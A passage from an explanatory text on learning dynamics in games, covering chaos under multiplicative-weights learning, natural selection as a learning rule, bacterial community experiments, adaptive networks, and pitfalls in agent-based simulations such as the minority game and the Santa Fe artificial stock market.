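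The size of these exponents is in dispute. Olszowiec (2016), in *Complex behaviour in cyclic competition bimatrix games*, repeated the calculation with a different numerical method and ran it to time 2,000. He found largest exponents of around 0.0001 in the zero-sum game and could not find any starting point with a value near 0.01. Values near 0.01 did appear between times 200 and 400, but the four exponents then failed a consistency check that those of Sato and colleagues passed. At 0.0001, a gap between nearby paths would grow by only about a fifth over the whole run, which is hard to tell from no growth. Olszowiec does not list his starting points for this case, so the two sets of numbers may describe different paths. He still describes the zero-sum game as chaotic, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly prediction fails.

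This chaos also disappears if the players explore at any rate above zero, because the game is zero-sum and Leonardos and colleagues proved that such exploration makes players settle in zero-sum games. In other games, Sato and Crutchfield found that learners with imperfect memory can still cycle or become chaotic. Chaos is more likely with more players. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* reports chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors when three players all face each other, and Sanders and colleagues found that chaos becomes typical in random games as players are added.

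### Do adaptive learning rates help?

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that chaos can persist even when drivers adapt their step sizes. The drivers in their model track the average difference in cost between the two roads. They take small steps when the difference is large and large steps when the roads seem about equally good, because trying the other road then adds little to their cost.

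This rule defeats its purpose in the two-road game because even chaotic traffic makes both roads equally slow on average. The measured difference therefore tends to zero, and the drivers end up taking their large steps. The theorem covers any b other than 0.5, provided that even the smallest allowed step is large enough for the population. In one simulation, a group that started at x = 0.2 reached a regular cycle with fixed steps but became chaotic with adaptive steps that approached the same size.

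The simulations also produced *transient chaos*, in which a group moves irregularly for a long time and then falls into a regular cycle. A Lyapunov exponent estimated before the change would be positive, so a researcher could mistake the behaviour for lasting chaos. The only practical protection is a long run, and nobody knows in advance how long is enough.

If the steps instead shrink all the way to zero and the population stays the same size, a eventually falls below the threshold. But Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the step shrinks as one over the square root of the number of days, traffic that grows as that square root is enough to keep the system chaotic. They suggest that even without growth, drivers in a city like New York might need hundreds of years for their regret to become negligible.

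### What can still be forecast

The log-odds show why the average flow still settles at the equilibrium when daily traffic is chaotic. Each day's learning subtracts a(x − b) from them, so adding up n days gives

average of (x − b) = (L at the start − L at the end) / (a n)

The log-odds stay within fixed limits, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows. At a = 15, x eventually stays between 0.297 and 0.994, and if it starts in that range, its average over n days differs from the equilibrium of 0.7 by at most about 0.4/n. The average over 100 days is therefore within about 0.004 of the equilibrium, although a forecast for day 100 alone would be little better than a guess.

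Some details of the path can be predictable too. At a = 15, the share on road one is always above 0.73 one day and below 0.69 the next, so busy and quiet days always alternate and only the size of the swings is chaotic.

Forecasting anything besides the average requires knowing how often each state occurs. An *invariant measure* is a distribution of states that another round of learning leaves unchanged. It is *natural* if the long-run frequencies of states match it for typical starting points in some region. Bielawski and colleagues use these measures to calculate long-run averages of costs, payoffs and regret in the two-road game. In an 80-day run at a = 15, road one carried more than 90% of the drivers on 25 days, and a natural measure would give the long-run frequency of such days. If several cycles or chaotic regions coexist, each has its own measure, so the forecast depends on where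 the group started. Extending the method to games with more variables is an open problem.

A model can also get these frequencies right when its predicted path is wrong. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) estimates the equations of the chaotic rock-paper-scissors game from a small amount of data. The estimated system's Poincaré sections are almost indistinguishable from the true system's. For a chaotic group, comparing these sections is a fairer test of a model than checking whether it predicts a particular day a year ahead.

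### When irregular motion does harm

In the two-road game, a share x of the drivers spends 30x minutes on the road and the rest spend 70(1 − x), so the average trip takes

30x² + 70(1 − x)² = 21 + 100(x − 0.7)²

minutes. Deviations in either direction add time, so they cannot cancel out as they do in the average flow. The average trip is 21 minutes at a = 8, 22.6 at a = 10 and about 27 at a = 15.

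Each road takes 21 minutes on average, but the average trip takes longer because more drivers are on a road on the days when it is slow. On day 3 of the chaotic example, 99% of drivers spent almost 30 minutes on road one while road two was nearly empty. A single driver who picked either road and never switched would average 21 minutes, so the others' regret is about 6 minutes a trip.

Whether irregular motion is harmful on average depends on how the quantity being measured varies with the state. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if a quantity's graph against the state is a straight line, its long-run average equals its equilibrium value. A road authority that charged one euro per car on road one could therefore forecast its annual revenue accurately even if the traffic were chaotic. If the graph curves upwards, as it does for travel time, the average is at least as high as the equilibrium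 value, and if it curves downwards, at most as high.

In the rock-paper-scissors game, chaos leaves each player's long-run average payoff the same as in equilibrium. Sato and colleagues add that payoffs vary more from round to round, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among commuters as more worrying, because they all want to avoid congestion but keep failing to coordinate.

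Predictable motion is also a risk because someone can exploit it. Sato and colleagues argue that a player whose opponent learns in a regular pattern can extrapolate the pattern and win more, and that chaos makes this difficult. But chaos doesn't always make it impossible. In the a = 15 example, a driver who noticed that the busy road alternates could take the other one every day and average about 10 minutes, compared with 27 for everybody else. This would stop working if many drivers learned to do it.

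## Testing the theory on biological networks

Most of the predictions so far rest on calculation and simulation. Biologists can test some of them experimentally on bacteria, because they can grow the same mixture of strains many times, change one condition, and observe dozens of generations within days. How well the results generalise to other learners depends on how closely natural selection resembles a learning rule.

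### Natural selection as a learning rule

A population of organisms that reproduce by copying themselves behaves exactly like a single learner that follows the multiplicative weights update with ε = 1. Each type's payoff is its *fitness* (the expected number of offspring) minus 1.

Sex breaks up combinations of genes, so the description of evolution as a single learner no longer works. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues replaced the single learner with a game in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) and developed the idea further in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014). Each gene is a player. Its actions are its *alleles*, the variants of the gene, and its strategy is the frequency of each allele in the population. All the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism that carries them.

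*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives an example with two genes, A and B. Allele b1 occurs in 40% of the population and b2 in 60%, independently of gene A, so the average fitness of each A allele is 0.4 times its fitness with b1 plus 0.6 times its fitness with b2.

| Allele | Fitness with b1 | Fitness with b2 | Average fitness | Share before | Share after |
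|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.174 |
| a2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 0.250 | 0.328 |
| a3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

The population's average fitness is 1.005, so the share of a2 rises to 0.25 × 1.32/1.005 = 0.328. Chastain and colleagues call an allele's average fitness its *mixability*. Sexual reproduction favours alleles that do well with many partners, whereas copying favours the best single combination.

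Under *weak selection*, all fitness values lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small s. If a combination of alleles has fitness 1 + sΔ, its payoff is Δ and each gene follows multiplicative weights with ε = s, so the strength of selection is the step size. The derivation assumes an infinite population in which each individual has one copy of each gene, mating is random, there is no mutation, and the alleles of different genes occur independently.

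Meir and Parkes point out that this independence does not last. In their example, when half of the inheritance involves recombination, 15.8% of the next generation carry a2 with b1, whereas independent alleles would give 16.7%. They also prove a version that doesn't assume independence, in which each gene's payoff depends on the combinations that actually occur. This version gives the next generation's allele frequencies exactly, for any strength of selection. But allele frequencies alone don't determine the combinations, so a simulation that runs multiplicative weights separately on each gene can diverge from the real population.

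The comparison also implies less about fitness than it seems to. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) likens selection to betting on football by giving more weight to experts with better records, which eventually works nearly as well as following the best expert. For genes, this means that regret, the shortfall from the best single allele, shrinks towards zero. Meir and Parkes object that any Nash equilibrium has zero regret, even a poor one. Suppose two genes have two alleles each, and fitness is 1.02 if both first alleles meet, 1.01 if both second alleles meet and 1 otherwise. If each first allele starts in less than a third of the population, multiplicative weights takes the population to the combination worth 1.01, where it stays. In Meir and Parkes's simulations of random fitness tables, most populations missed the best combination. Stronger selection made them settle faster,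 but not on better combinations. Without weak selection, a sexual population may never settle, and biologists have constructed four-by-four fitness tables for which this happens.

Another disagreement concerns diversity. Chastain and colleagues proved that random fitness tables have, on average, exponentially many equilibria in which many alleles survive, and concluded that selection need not remove much diversity. But we can tell little from the number of equilibria about which ones a population reaches. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) proves that with two genes, and no ties within any row or column of the fitness table, almost every starting point leads to a single surviving allele per gene. The paper compares the mixed equilibria to a coin standing on its edge. In the example with 1.02 and 1.01, the mixed equilibrium is the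 point where each first allele has exactly a third of the population. So in this model diversity has to come from something other than selection, such as mutation.

### Three strains and two kinds of mixing

Selection itself can sometimes preserve diversity among competing strains, which don't share a payoff. Some *Escherichia coli* bacteria release colicins, toxins that kill sensitive cells of the same species. The review *Spatial structure* explains how this creates a game of rock-paper-scissors. Producers kill sensitive cells, and sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth. Resistant cells outgrow producers because making colicins slows the producers' population growth further, often because cells burst to release the toxin.

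In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three such strains together in shaken flasks, where every cell could meet every other, and on plates. For one set of plates, they preserved the bacteria's positions at each transfer to fresh plates, so each cell interacted only with its neighbours. For another set, they scrambled the positions at each transfer. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* reports that all three strains coexisted when interaction was local, and one took over when it was not. The scrambled plates are an important control because they show that growing on a surface is not enough for all three to coexist.

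The cycle explains the collapse. In a well-mixed population, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere. Once they are gone, no other strain limits the resistant cells, which outgrow the producers. Under replicator dynamics, a strain's share could become tiny and recover, but a real population consists of whole cells, so a strain whose share falls below one cell is extinct. On the undisturbed plates, a strain that disappeared from one patch survived in others and could return.

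Even when interaction is local, the patches keep changing. In a grid simulation of the same game, *Resilience, tipping, and hydra effects in public health* describes clusters of each strain continually overrunning clusters of the next, while each strain averages a third of the total in the long run. Counts of the whole plate would look much steadier than the patches seen under a microscope.

In a cycle, a strain's strength can also be a poor guide to its survival. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* describes three engineered strains, each with a different toxin and immunity to the toxin of the strain it attacks, and finds that the weakest survives. This can happen when A barely harms B, B strongly harms C, and C strongly harms A. Because A does little damage, B stays common and eliminates C, A's only enemy, and A can then displace B. Unlike most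 economists, biologists can change the payoffs directly, by engineering their strains. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, for example, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) tuned the growth rates of three strains to produce both cycles and fixed rankings.

### From two species to forty-eight

May's criterion predicts that a community becomes unstable as the number of species or the strength of their interactions grows. Hu, Amor and colleagues varied both in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (2022). They assembled communities of two to 48 species from a library of 48 kinds of bacteria. They strengthened the interactions by adding food, which lets populations grow larger and change their environment more, for instance by raising its acidity.

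With few species or weak interactions, all the species survived at steady numbers. As either quantity rose, some species died out while the rest remained steady. Beyond a further boundary, the populations kept fluctuating. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, emphasise that communities generally lose species before they lose stability. May's original argument doesn't include the middle phase, because it assumes that every species survives. Extinctions also delay instability, because May's stability criterion is easier to satisfy with fewer species.

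The theory behind the test is the Lotka–Volterra model, to which Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, add a trickle of arriving cells:

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (1 − Σ αᵢⱼ Nⱼ) + D

Nᵢ is the abundance of species i, as a fraction of what it would reach alone. The sum runs over all species j, and αᵢⱼ measures how strongly species j inhibits species i, with αᵢᵢ = 1. D is the rate of arrival. If two species inhibit each other with α = 0.5 and D is negligible, both settle at 1/1.5, or two thirds of what they would reach alone. If α = 2, whichever species becomes common first keeps the other out.

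In this 2025 experiment, the researchers built 17 communities from 20 species each and gave them plenty of food. Every day they diluted the cultures 30-fold, which allows about five doublings, and added a few cells of every species. Eight communities fluctuated and nine settled. With little food, every community settled.

The researchers classified a community as fluctuating if its biomass varied by more than a set amount between days four and six. That period is too short to reliably distinguish a lasting cycle from slow convergence, but the experiment continued to day twelve, and the fluctuating communities kept varying over a similar range. The researchers attribute this to interactions between species, because the populations were too large for chance births and deaths to matter much. They do not determine whether the fluctuations are cycles or chaos.

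They then added a new species to each community in repeated trials. The newcomer established itself in 8 of 61 trials with fluctuating communities but in only 1 of 60 with stable ones. Growth in isolation did not predict which newcomers would succeed. The species that grew fastest alone, a *Bacillus*, succeeded in 2 of 37 trials, while a *Pseudomonas* species with typical growth succeeded in 16 of 35.

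MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes a theory in which only the strength of interactions matters, not whether they are predatory, competitive or cooperative. Competition dominated in the experiments, so they can't establish this, and Allesina and Tang's calculations suggest that the type of interaction matters a great deal. Adding food is also an imperfect way to vary interaction strength, because it changes growth and acidity too. This is a smaller worry, since the 2025 team added acidity to their model and found similar predictions.

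Outside the laboratory, researchers have to work out whether fluctuations come from the community itself or from its surroundings. Aparicio and Liu report that most of the day-to-day variation in human gut bacteria comes from outside factors such as diet. They do not determine whether all or only some of the gut species coexist stably, or how far the gut is from the fluctuating phase.

### Networks whose connections adapt

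In all these models the links stay fixed while the agents change. Sawicki and colleagues separate a network's *function*, the changing states of its members, from its *structure*, the connections between them. In an adaptive network, function and structure affect each other. For example, a person who enjoys working with one colleague may arrange to work with her more often, which changes whose choices affect him later.

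*Global adaptation in networks of selfish components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) shows that when agents adjust their own links for their own benefit, the links change as they would under *Hebbian learning*, the principle that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Networks trained this way can act as an *associative memory*, which recovers a complete pattern from a damaged version.

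Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan each use one of two messaging apps. Write s = +1 for app one and s = −1 for app two. Agent i's payoff is

Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over the other three. A positive wᵢⱼ means that i gains from matching j, and a negative one means that i gains from differing. If i can change wᵢⱼ a little, the change that raises its payoff has the same sign as sᵢsⱼ. It should value matching the people it already matches and value differing from the rest. With steps of 0.1, the rule is

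new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + 0.1 sᵢ sⱼ

All the links start at zero. For ten weeks an employer requires Ana and Ben to use app one and Cleo and Dan to use app two. Ana's link to Ben rises to +1, her links to Cleo and Dan fall to −1, and the others' links change in the same way. The employer then drops the requirement, and the links stop changing. Later Ben's phone breaks, and his new phone has only app two. Each agent can now add up wᵢⱼsⱼ over the others and choose app one if the total is positive.

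| | Current app | Total | Better app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | one | +1 | one |
| Ben | two | +3 | one |
| Cleo | two | −1 | two |
| Dan | two | −1 | two |

Only Ben gains by switching, so he goes back to app one and the old pattern returns. If Ben and Cleo had both changed apps, the old pattern would have returned if either of them reacted first, but if Ana or Dan had reacted first, everyone would have ended up on the opposite app from the one they used in the old pattern, because the links record only who matches whom.

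Associative memories can also generalise. For example, ten agents might never complete a pattern because a different one deviates each week. Over ten weeks, the link between any two agents moves the wrong way in the two weeks when one of them deviates, and the right way in the other eight. The links therefore store the complete pattern, although the group has never produced it. (With four agents over four weeks, the right and wrong moves would cancel.) Watson and colleagues use this kind of generalisation to explain how a group of self-interested agents can become more efficient as a whole.

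The rule also affects stability. It adds the same amount to wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ, so the learned part is fully reciprocal even if the original interests conflict. If the learned part grows large enough to outweigh those interests, agents who move one at a time settle instead of endlessly reacting to each other's moves.

So a group can acquire an ability that no member has. Ana knows only that she likes to match Ben and differ from Cleo and Dan, and nobody remembers the whole pattern or intends to restore it. But the rule doesn't select good patterns. Suppose each link had started at +0.2, so that everyone mildly preferred a single shared app. After ten weeks apart, the links between the two pairs would be −0.8, and the division would persist without the employer. By their original payoffs, the agents would each get −0.2, compared with 0.6 if they all shared an app. By their new payoffs, they would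 each get 2.8 and have no reason to change. To improve, the group probably has to pass through many different settled states while the links change slowly, so that the links reflect what good outcomes have in common rather than one accidental outcome.

The argument is mathematical and depends on agents being able to change how others affect them. Friends and trading partners often can, but a driver can't choose whether the car in front delays them.

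### From bacteria to software

The bacterial experiments are good evidence that a few measurements of a whole community can predict its general behaviour, and that who interacts with whom can determine which types survive. They are weaker evidence about particular learning rules. Because the Lotka–Volterra equations are equivalent to replicator dynamics after a change of variables, the results apply most directly to agents that learn in small steps and hardly explore.

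Bacterial populations change gradually because even the best type has a limited growth rate, whereas software can switch from one action to another overnight. Bacteria are therefore a poor test of the overshooting that made the commuters' behaviour unstable.

Bacteria are also slower to change because, in these experiments, a successful type spreads mainly through its descendants. By contrast, a company can install a successful program on thousands of machines at once. The copies then respond alike, so their effects on the rest of the network don't cancel out the way effects do in May's random matrix.

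Extinction has no exact equivalent in software. An extinct strain stays extinct unless new cells arrive, which is why the researchers added a few every day. A program that explores can return to an action it has not used for a year, so exploration partly serves the same purpose as adding cells. Extinction also removes a species' effects on the others, which can help the surviving populations stabilise. But a trading program that loses money may keep running, and keep affecting everyone else, for as long as its owner pays for it.

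## Building and running a simulation of learning agents

When there is no theorem or suitable experiment to rely on, an analyst can build an *agent-based model*, a computer simulation that tracks each agent separately and records how the whole system behaves. But a simulation always produces some result, and an interesting one can come from a poorly chosen setting or a programming error.

The work has eight steps, each with its own usual error.

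| Step | Usual error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the question and choose an outcome measure | Choosing the measure after seeing the results | Other reasonable measures show no effect |
| Start with the simplest agents | Crediting learning with an effect of the rules | Agents that act at random produce it too |
| Fix the order of moves and the starting conditions | Letting everyone update at once because it is easy to program | The result vanishes when agents act at different times |
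| Choose learning and exploration rates | Tuning them until the expected pattern appears | Slightly different rates destroy the pattern |
| Set a stopping rule | Stopping during a long transient | The first and second halves of the run have different averages |
| Run many random seeds | Relying on one lucky seed | Other seeds give other answers |
| Vary one factor at a time | Changing several settings together | Nobody can tell which setting mattered |
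| Report the spread as well as the mean | Reporting only the mean | Readers can't tell a real difference from chance |

Simple agents are useful in a simulation even if they are unrealistic, because they can show which results don't depend on learning. Das (2016), in *Multiagent Systems Modeling*, describes the auction model of Gode and Sunder, in which traders name random prices within their budgets. The goods go mostly to the traders who value them most, so the auction's rules and the budgets are enough to explain this efficiency. Cliff and Bruten later found that the random traders' prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Traders that learn what profit margin to ask for produce prices more like those of people. Learning therefore helps to explain the prices in this market, but it isn't needed to explain the efficiency.

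### From a crowded bar to the minority game

In Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), 100 people decide every Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 go, and they know only the past attendance figures. No forecast can be right if everybody believes it, because if everyone expects the bar to be full, nobody will go. Each person therefore has several forecasting rules and acts on whichever has recently worked best.

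The individuals' beliefs never settle, but attendance fluctuates around 60. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes Arthur's explanation that if 70% of the rules forecast more than 60 visitors for a long time, only about 30 people would come. This would discredit those rules and favour rules that forecast about 30.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the *minority game*. An odd number N of agents each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the less popular side win. It resembles the choice between two equal roads, except that agents learn only which side won in each of the last m rounds. Each agent has a few tables that name a side for every possible history. (Physicists call these tables "strategies", which here would be confusing.) With m = 2, an agent might have these two:

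| Last two winners | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, review the game and its variants. The basic algorithm is short:

1. Give each agent two randomly filled tables, set all scores to zero and invent a history of m winners.
2. Let each agent look up the history in its higher-scoring table and choose the side it finds there. If the scores are equal, the agent tosses a coin.
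3. Count the agents on each side. The smaller group wins.
4. Add a point to every table that named the winning side for this history, and subtract a point from every other table, whether or not its owner used it.
5. Add the new winner to the history, drop the oldest and go back to step 2.

Suppose the history is 0, 0 and the example agent's coin toss selects table A, so it chooses side 1. If side 0 wins, table A's score falls to −1 and table B's rises to +1. In the next round the agent uses table B because it has the higher score. The last two winners are again 0, 0, so the agent chooses side 0.

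The outcome measure is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two groups (agents on side 1 minus agents on side 0). Smaller fluctuations in this difference mean more winners. Agents who toss coins give a baseline of σ²/N = 1. With 101 agents, the best possible value is about 0.01, which occurs when the groups always number 50 and 51.

### The change near 0.34

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game 32 times for each memory length, with 101 agents that each had two tables.

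| Memory m | 2^m/N | Fluctuations | Can the agents use the history to predict the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | Much larger than with coin tossing | No |
| 5 | 0.32 | Smaller than with coin tossing | No |
| 6 | 0.63 | Smallest | Yes |
| Very long | Large | Almost as with coin tossing | Hardly |

They then varied N as well, and found that σ²/N depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N. Varying only m or only N would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to vary factors together after varying each alone.

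When memories are short, the agents herd. The first time a particular history occurs, they divide almost evenly. Suppose side 1 wins. Every table that lists side 1 for this history gains a point, so when the history recurs, any agent with at least one such table tends to use it. Only a quarter of the agents have two tables that both list side 0, so about 76 of the 101 choose side 1 and lose. The tables that list side 0 then gain a point, which restores the balance, and the cycle can begin again.

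The number of possible tables grows with memory length m as 2^(2^m) and already exceeds four billion at m = 5, but most tables differ from many others in only a few rows. Moro explains in *The Minority Game* that only about 2^m are completely different. If N is much larger than 2^m, many agents have similar tables and act together as a crowd. Near the best ratio of 2^m to N, one crowd is often matched by another that does the opposite. At much larger ratios, the agents act almost independently.

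To locate the change, let W be +1 when side 1 wins and −1 when side 0 wins. For each history h, take the average of W over the rounds that follow it. The *predictability* of the game is

H = (1/2^m) Σ (average of W after h)²

where the sum runs over all histories. Below the critical ratio H is zero, so the last m winners do not help anyone predict the next. Above it, one side wins more often after some histories. For very large groups, theorists calculated the critical ratio as 0.3374. With 101 agents, this means 2^m = 34, or a memory of about 5.1 rounds. Memory comes in whole rounds, so the change falls between 5 and 6, as Savit and colleagues found. For 1,001 agents it would fall between 8 and 9.

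To coordinate, the agents seem to need a common history more than a true one. When the physicist Andrea Cavagna gave all of them the same random history instead of the real one, the fluctuations hardly changed. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* later found that the real history does matter if the ratio of possible histories to agents is below about 0.2, which with 101 agents means a memory of four rounds or fewer.

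### Who moves when, and from where

All the agents in the basic game move at once, unlike traders in a market. Mosetti, Challet and Solomon (2009), in *Structure-preserving desynchronization of minority games*, had them take turns in a fixed order, and the change of behaviour still occurred. But when each agent acted with probability 1/N at every step, so that one agent moved per step on average but in no fixed order, the change disappeared throughout the range they tested. A modeller who had tested only the fixed order would have concluded that the result didn't depend on timing. Real traders act at irregular times, so the critical ratio may have no counterpart in a market.

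Differences in speed can also be mistaken for differences in skill. Mosetti and colleagues gave some agents shorter delays than others, and the faster agents earned more. A few even made a profit on average, although the players as a group always lose. Anyone who compares two learning rules should therefore give both the same reaction time.

Savit and colleagues found that the invented history in step 1 made no material difference to the long-run results. The starting scores, however, can affect them. In simulations that Moro reports, each agent started with 100 points on one of its two tables and none on the other. Below the critical ratio, this permanently removed the large fluctuations. Above it, the group reached the same state as it did without this head start.

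The learning and exploration rates have similar effects. If scores count only the last few rounds, the agents do no better than coin tossers at any ratio. If agents sometimes use their lower-scoring table, the fluctuations below the critical ratio can become much smaller. The strong herding at short memories therefore depends on equal starting scores and no exploration, neither of which is likely among real drivers or traders.

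### When to stop and how often to repeat

Savit and colleagues generally needed 10,000 rounds for stable results, but 100,000 for their largest groups. Averages also need to exclude the early rounds. For 300 agents, *Strategy correlations and timing of adaptation in Minority Games* discards 25,000 steps before measuring the next 25,000. Mosetti and colleagues scaled the discarded period with the size of the problem, dropping 200 × N × 2^m steps for N agents with a memory of m. For 101 agents with a memory of four, that is 323,200 steps. If the agents take turns, only one moves in each step.

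A *random seed* is a number that determines all the chance events in a run, so that anyone can repeat it exactly. In the minority game, the seed also determines which tables the agents receive. Savit and colleagues found that runs with the same memory length m differed widely when m was below 6, but only slightly when it was 6 or more. So one seed would have been nearly enough at m = 8 but quite misleading at m = 3.

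The spread between runs also affects how accurate the mean is. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 32 runs, the standard error is about 18% of the standard deviation, and halving that error would take 128 runs. More runs make the mean more accurate but don't reduce the spread. Someone who has to manage one particular group needs to know the spread, because that group corresponds to a single run.

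### The Santa Fe stock market

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) simulates a market to test whether learning traders would find the textbook price, the one they would all agree on if they forecast correctly. Each of 25 traders divides its money between a safe bond and a share with a fluctuating dividend. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, such as "if the price has risen for three periods and is not above 16 times the dividend divided by the interest rate, expect next period's price plus dividend to be 96% of today's". Traders rely on the rules that have recently been most accurate. Every so often, a *genetic algorithm* replaces poor rules with altered copies and mixtures of better ones.

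Before the experiments, Arthur and colleagues made two checks that any modeller could copy. They first fixed all the traders' rules at the textbook forecast and confirmed that the market produced the textbook price. They then showed the traders a textbook price series and confirmed that each trader learned roughly the right forecast.

They ran the market for 250,000 periods with 25 seeds, first with slow learning and then with faster learning. These are the medians:

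| | Rules revised every 1,000 periods | Rules revised every 250 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.100 | 2.101 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |

Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and is zero for a normal distribution. With slow learning, the price stayed near the textbook value. With faster learning, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, and the traders used more rules based on past price trends (*technical trading*). The standard deviation hardly differed, so measuring only volatility would have missed the effect of learning speed. The bubbles were hard to see in the price itself, so Arthur and colleagues calculated the textbook price from the same random dividends the traders received and looked at the difference between the two prices.

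Technical trading took about 150,000 periods to level off, so a shorter run would have ended while it was still rising. The faster market also used different settings for how the genetic algorithm combined rules and how quickly traders updated their estimates of accuracy. Arthur and colleagues later found that changing only the revision interval gave materially the same results.

They call the faster learning more realistic, but they also say that a period need not correspond to a trading day, so data on how often real traders change their minds can't show which speed is right. It would be circular to choose a speed because it produces realistic prices and then cite those prices as evidence for the model. A modeller can reduce this risk by fixing the settings in advance, or by testing the model on a pattern that wasn't used to choose them.

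### A biased mutation

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, traced much of the technical trading to a fault in the genetic algorithm. Each position in a rule either contains a condition, such as "the price is above its recent average", or is blank. When the algorithm mutated a position, a condition became blank with probability 2/3, and a blank became a condition with probability 2/3. If a share P of the positions contained conditions before mutation, the share afterwards was

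P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3

If P is 5%, 65% of the positions that mutation changes end up with conditions. Repeated mutation alone pushes the share of positions with conditions towards one half, whether or not the conditions are useful. Faster learning means more mutation, so conditions about price trends would become more common even if nobody profited from them.

Ehrentreich replaced this mutation with an almost neutral one, and technical trading no longer emerged at any learning speed. The traders eventually dropped all their conditions. To test whether they had lost the ability to use them, he gave the market a dividend that rose and fell in a regular pattern. The traders then used conditions extensively and made better forecasts than traders who had none.

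Without the fault, learning speed still had an effect, but a weaker one. With revisions every 250 periods, excess kurtosis was 0.001, compared with 0.320 in an earlier version of the market that had the fault. It was only 0.05 with revisions every 20 periods, but reached 9.0 with revisions every period. Fast learning can therefore still make the market erratic, but it has to be much faster than Arthur and colleagues thought.

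At least one doubtful result from this market may have a cause other than the fault. Joshi, Parker and Bedau found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* that each trader earned more by using technical rules, although all would have earned more if nobody used them. In Ehrentreich's corrected market, technical traders had only a slight advantage, and only in the early periods, before the price had reached equilibrium. He suspects that the earlier finding came from this warm-up phase. His later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, suggests that technical trading might also exist because rules that are not the fittest can survive when selection is weak.

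### Nasdaq's change to cents

In the late 1990s, the Nasdaq stock exchange was preparing to quote share prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, and it commissioned a simulation to find out what might go wrong. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model, which Outkin helped to build. It contained investors and market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. The modellers had records that identified the dealer in each trade, so they could partly reconstruct real dealers' strategies for some of the simulated dealers. Others used Q-learning and similar methods, which the modellers hoped would discover tactics nobody had tried yet.

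Nasdaq made the change from March 2001 onwards.

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect the shares' value less well | Strong but indirect evidence of this |
| Trading volume will rise by between 15% and 600% | Real people traded less than the simulated agents |
| Effects on investors' wealth will be unclear | Some kinds of investor did not benefit |
| Dealers' strategies will change abruptly | Clear evidence of this |
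| Gaps between buying and selling prices will cluster at certain values | Quotes clustered significantly |
| Parasitic strategies may work better | More trading ahead of customers' orders |

The volume comparison comes from CFO, a business magazine, which reported a talk by Vince Darley, another of the model's builders. The other outcomes come from Outkin's summary.

The prediction about parasitic strategies is the most impressive, because people who held the usual view that smaller price steps are good for investors could have missed the harm. If a customer offers to buy a large number of shares at $20, a trader who wants to buy first has to offer more. When prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, that cost an extra 6.25 cents per share, but after the change it cost only one cent.

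The other predictions are weaker evidence for the model. Forecasts of a change between 15% and 600%, or of unclear effects, are hard to get wrong. Dealers' strategies had already changed abruptly in 1997, when Nasdaq moved from eighths to sixteenths, so predicting an abrupt change didn't require a simulation. Outkin is also judging his own work, and share prices were falling steeply in 2001 for other reasons. The study supports using such models to look for unpleasant side effects of a new rule, but it gives little reason to trust their numerical forecasts.

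### What is feasible in 2026

In 2009, Mosetti and colleagues calculated that a single run with one long-memory setting would take 150 minutes, so the 200 runs they wanted would have taken 20 days. Runs with different seeds are independent, so 200 processor cores could finish them all in 150 minutes, even at 2009 speeds. In 2026 a modeller can rent that many cores for an evening. Repeating Savit and colleagues' experiment for 16 memory lengths takes about 517 million choices, which a laptop can compute in minutes. Free toolkits such as NetLogo and Mesa help modellers manage schedules and seeds and vary settings systematically, while FLAME GPU runs very large populations on graphics processors. For models of this size, computing time is no longer a good reason to use only one seed or test only one schedule.

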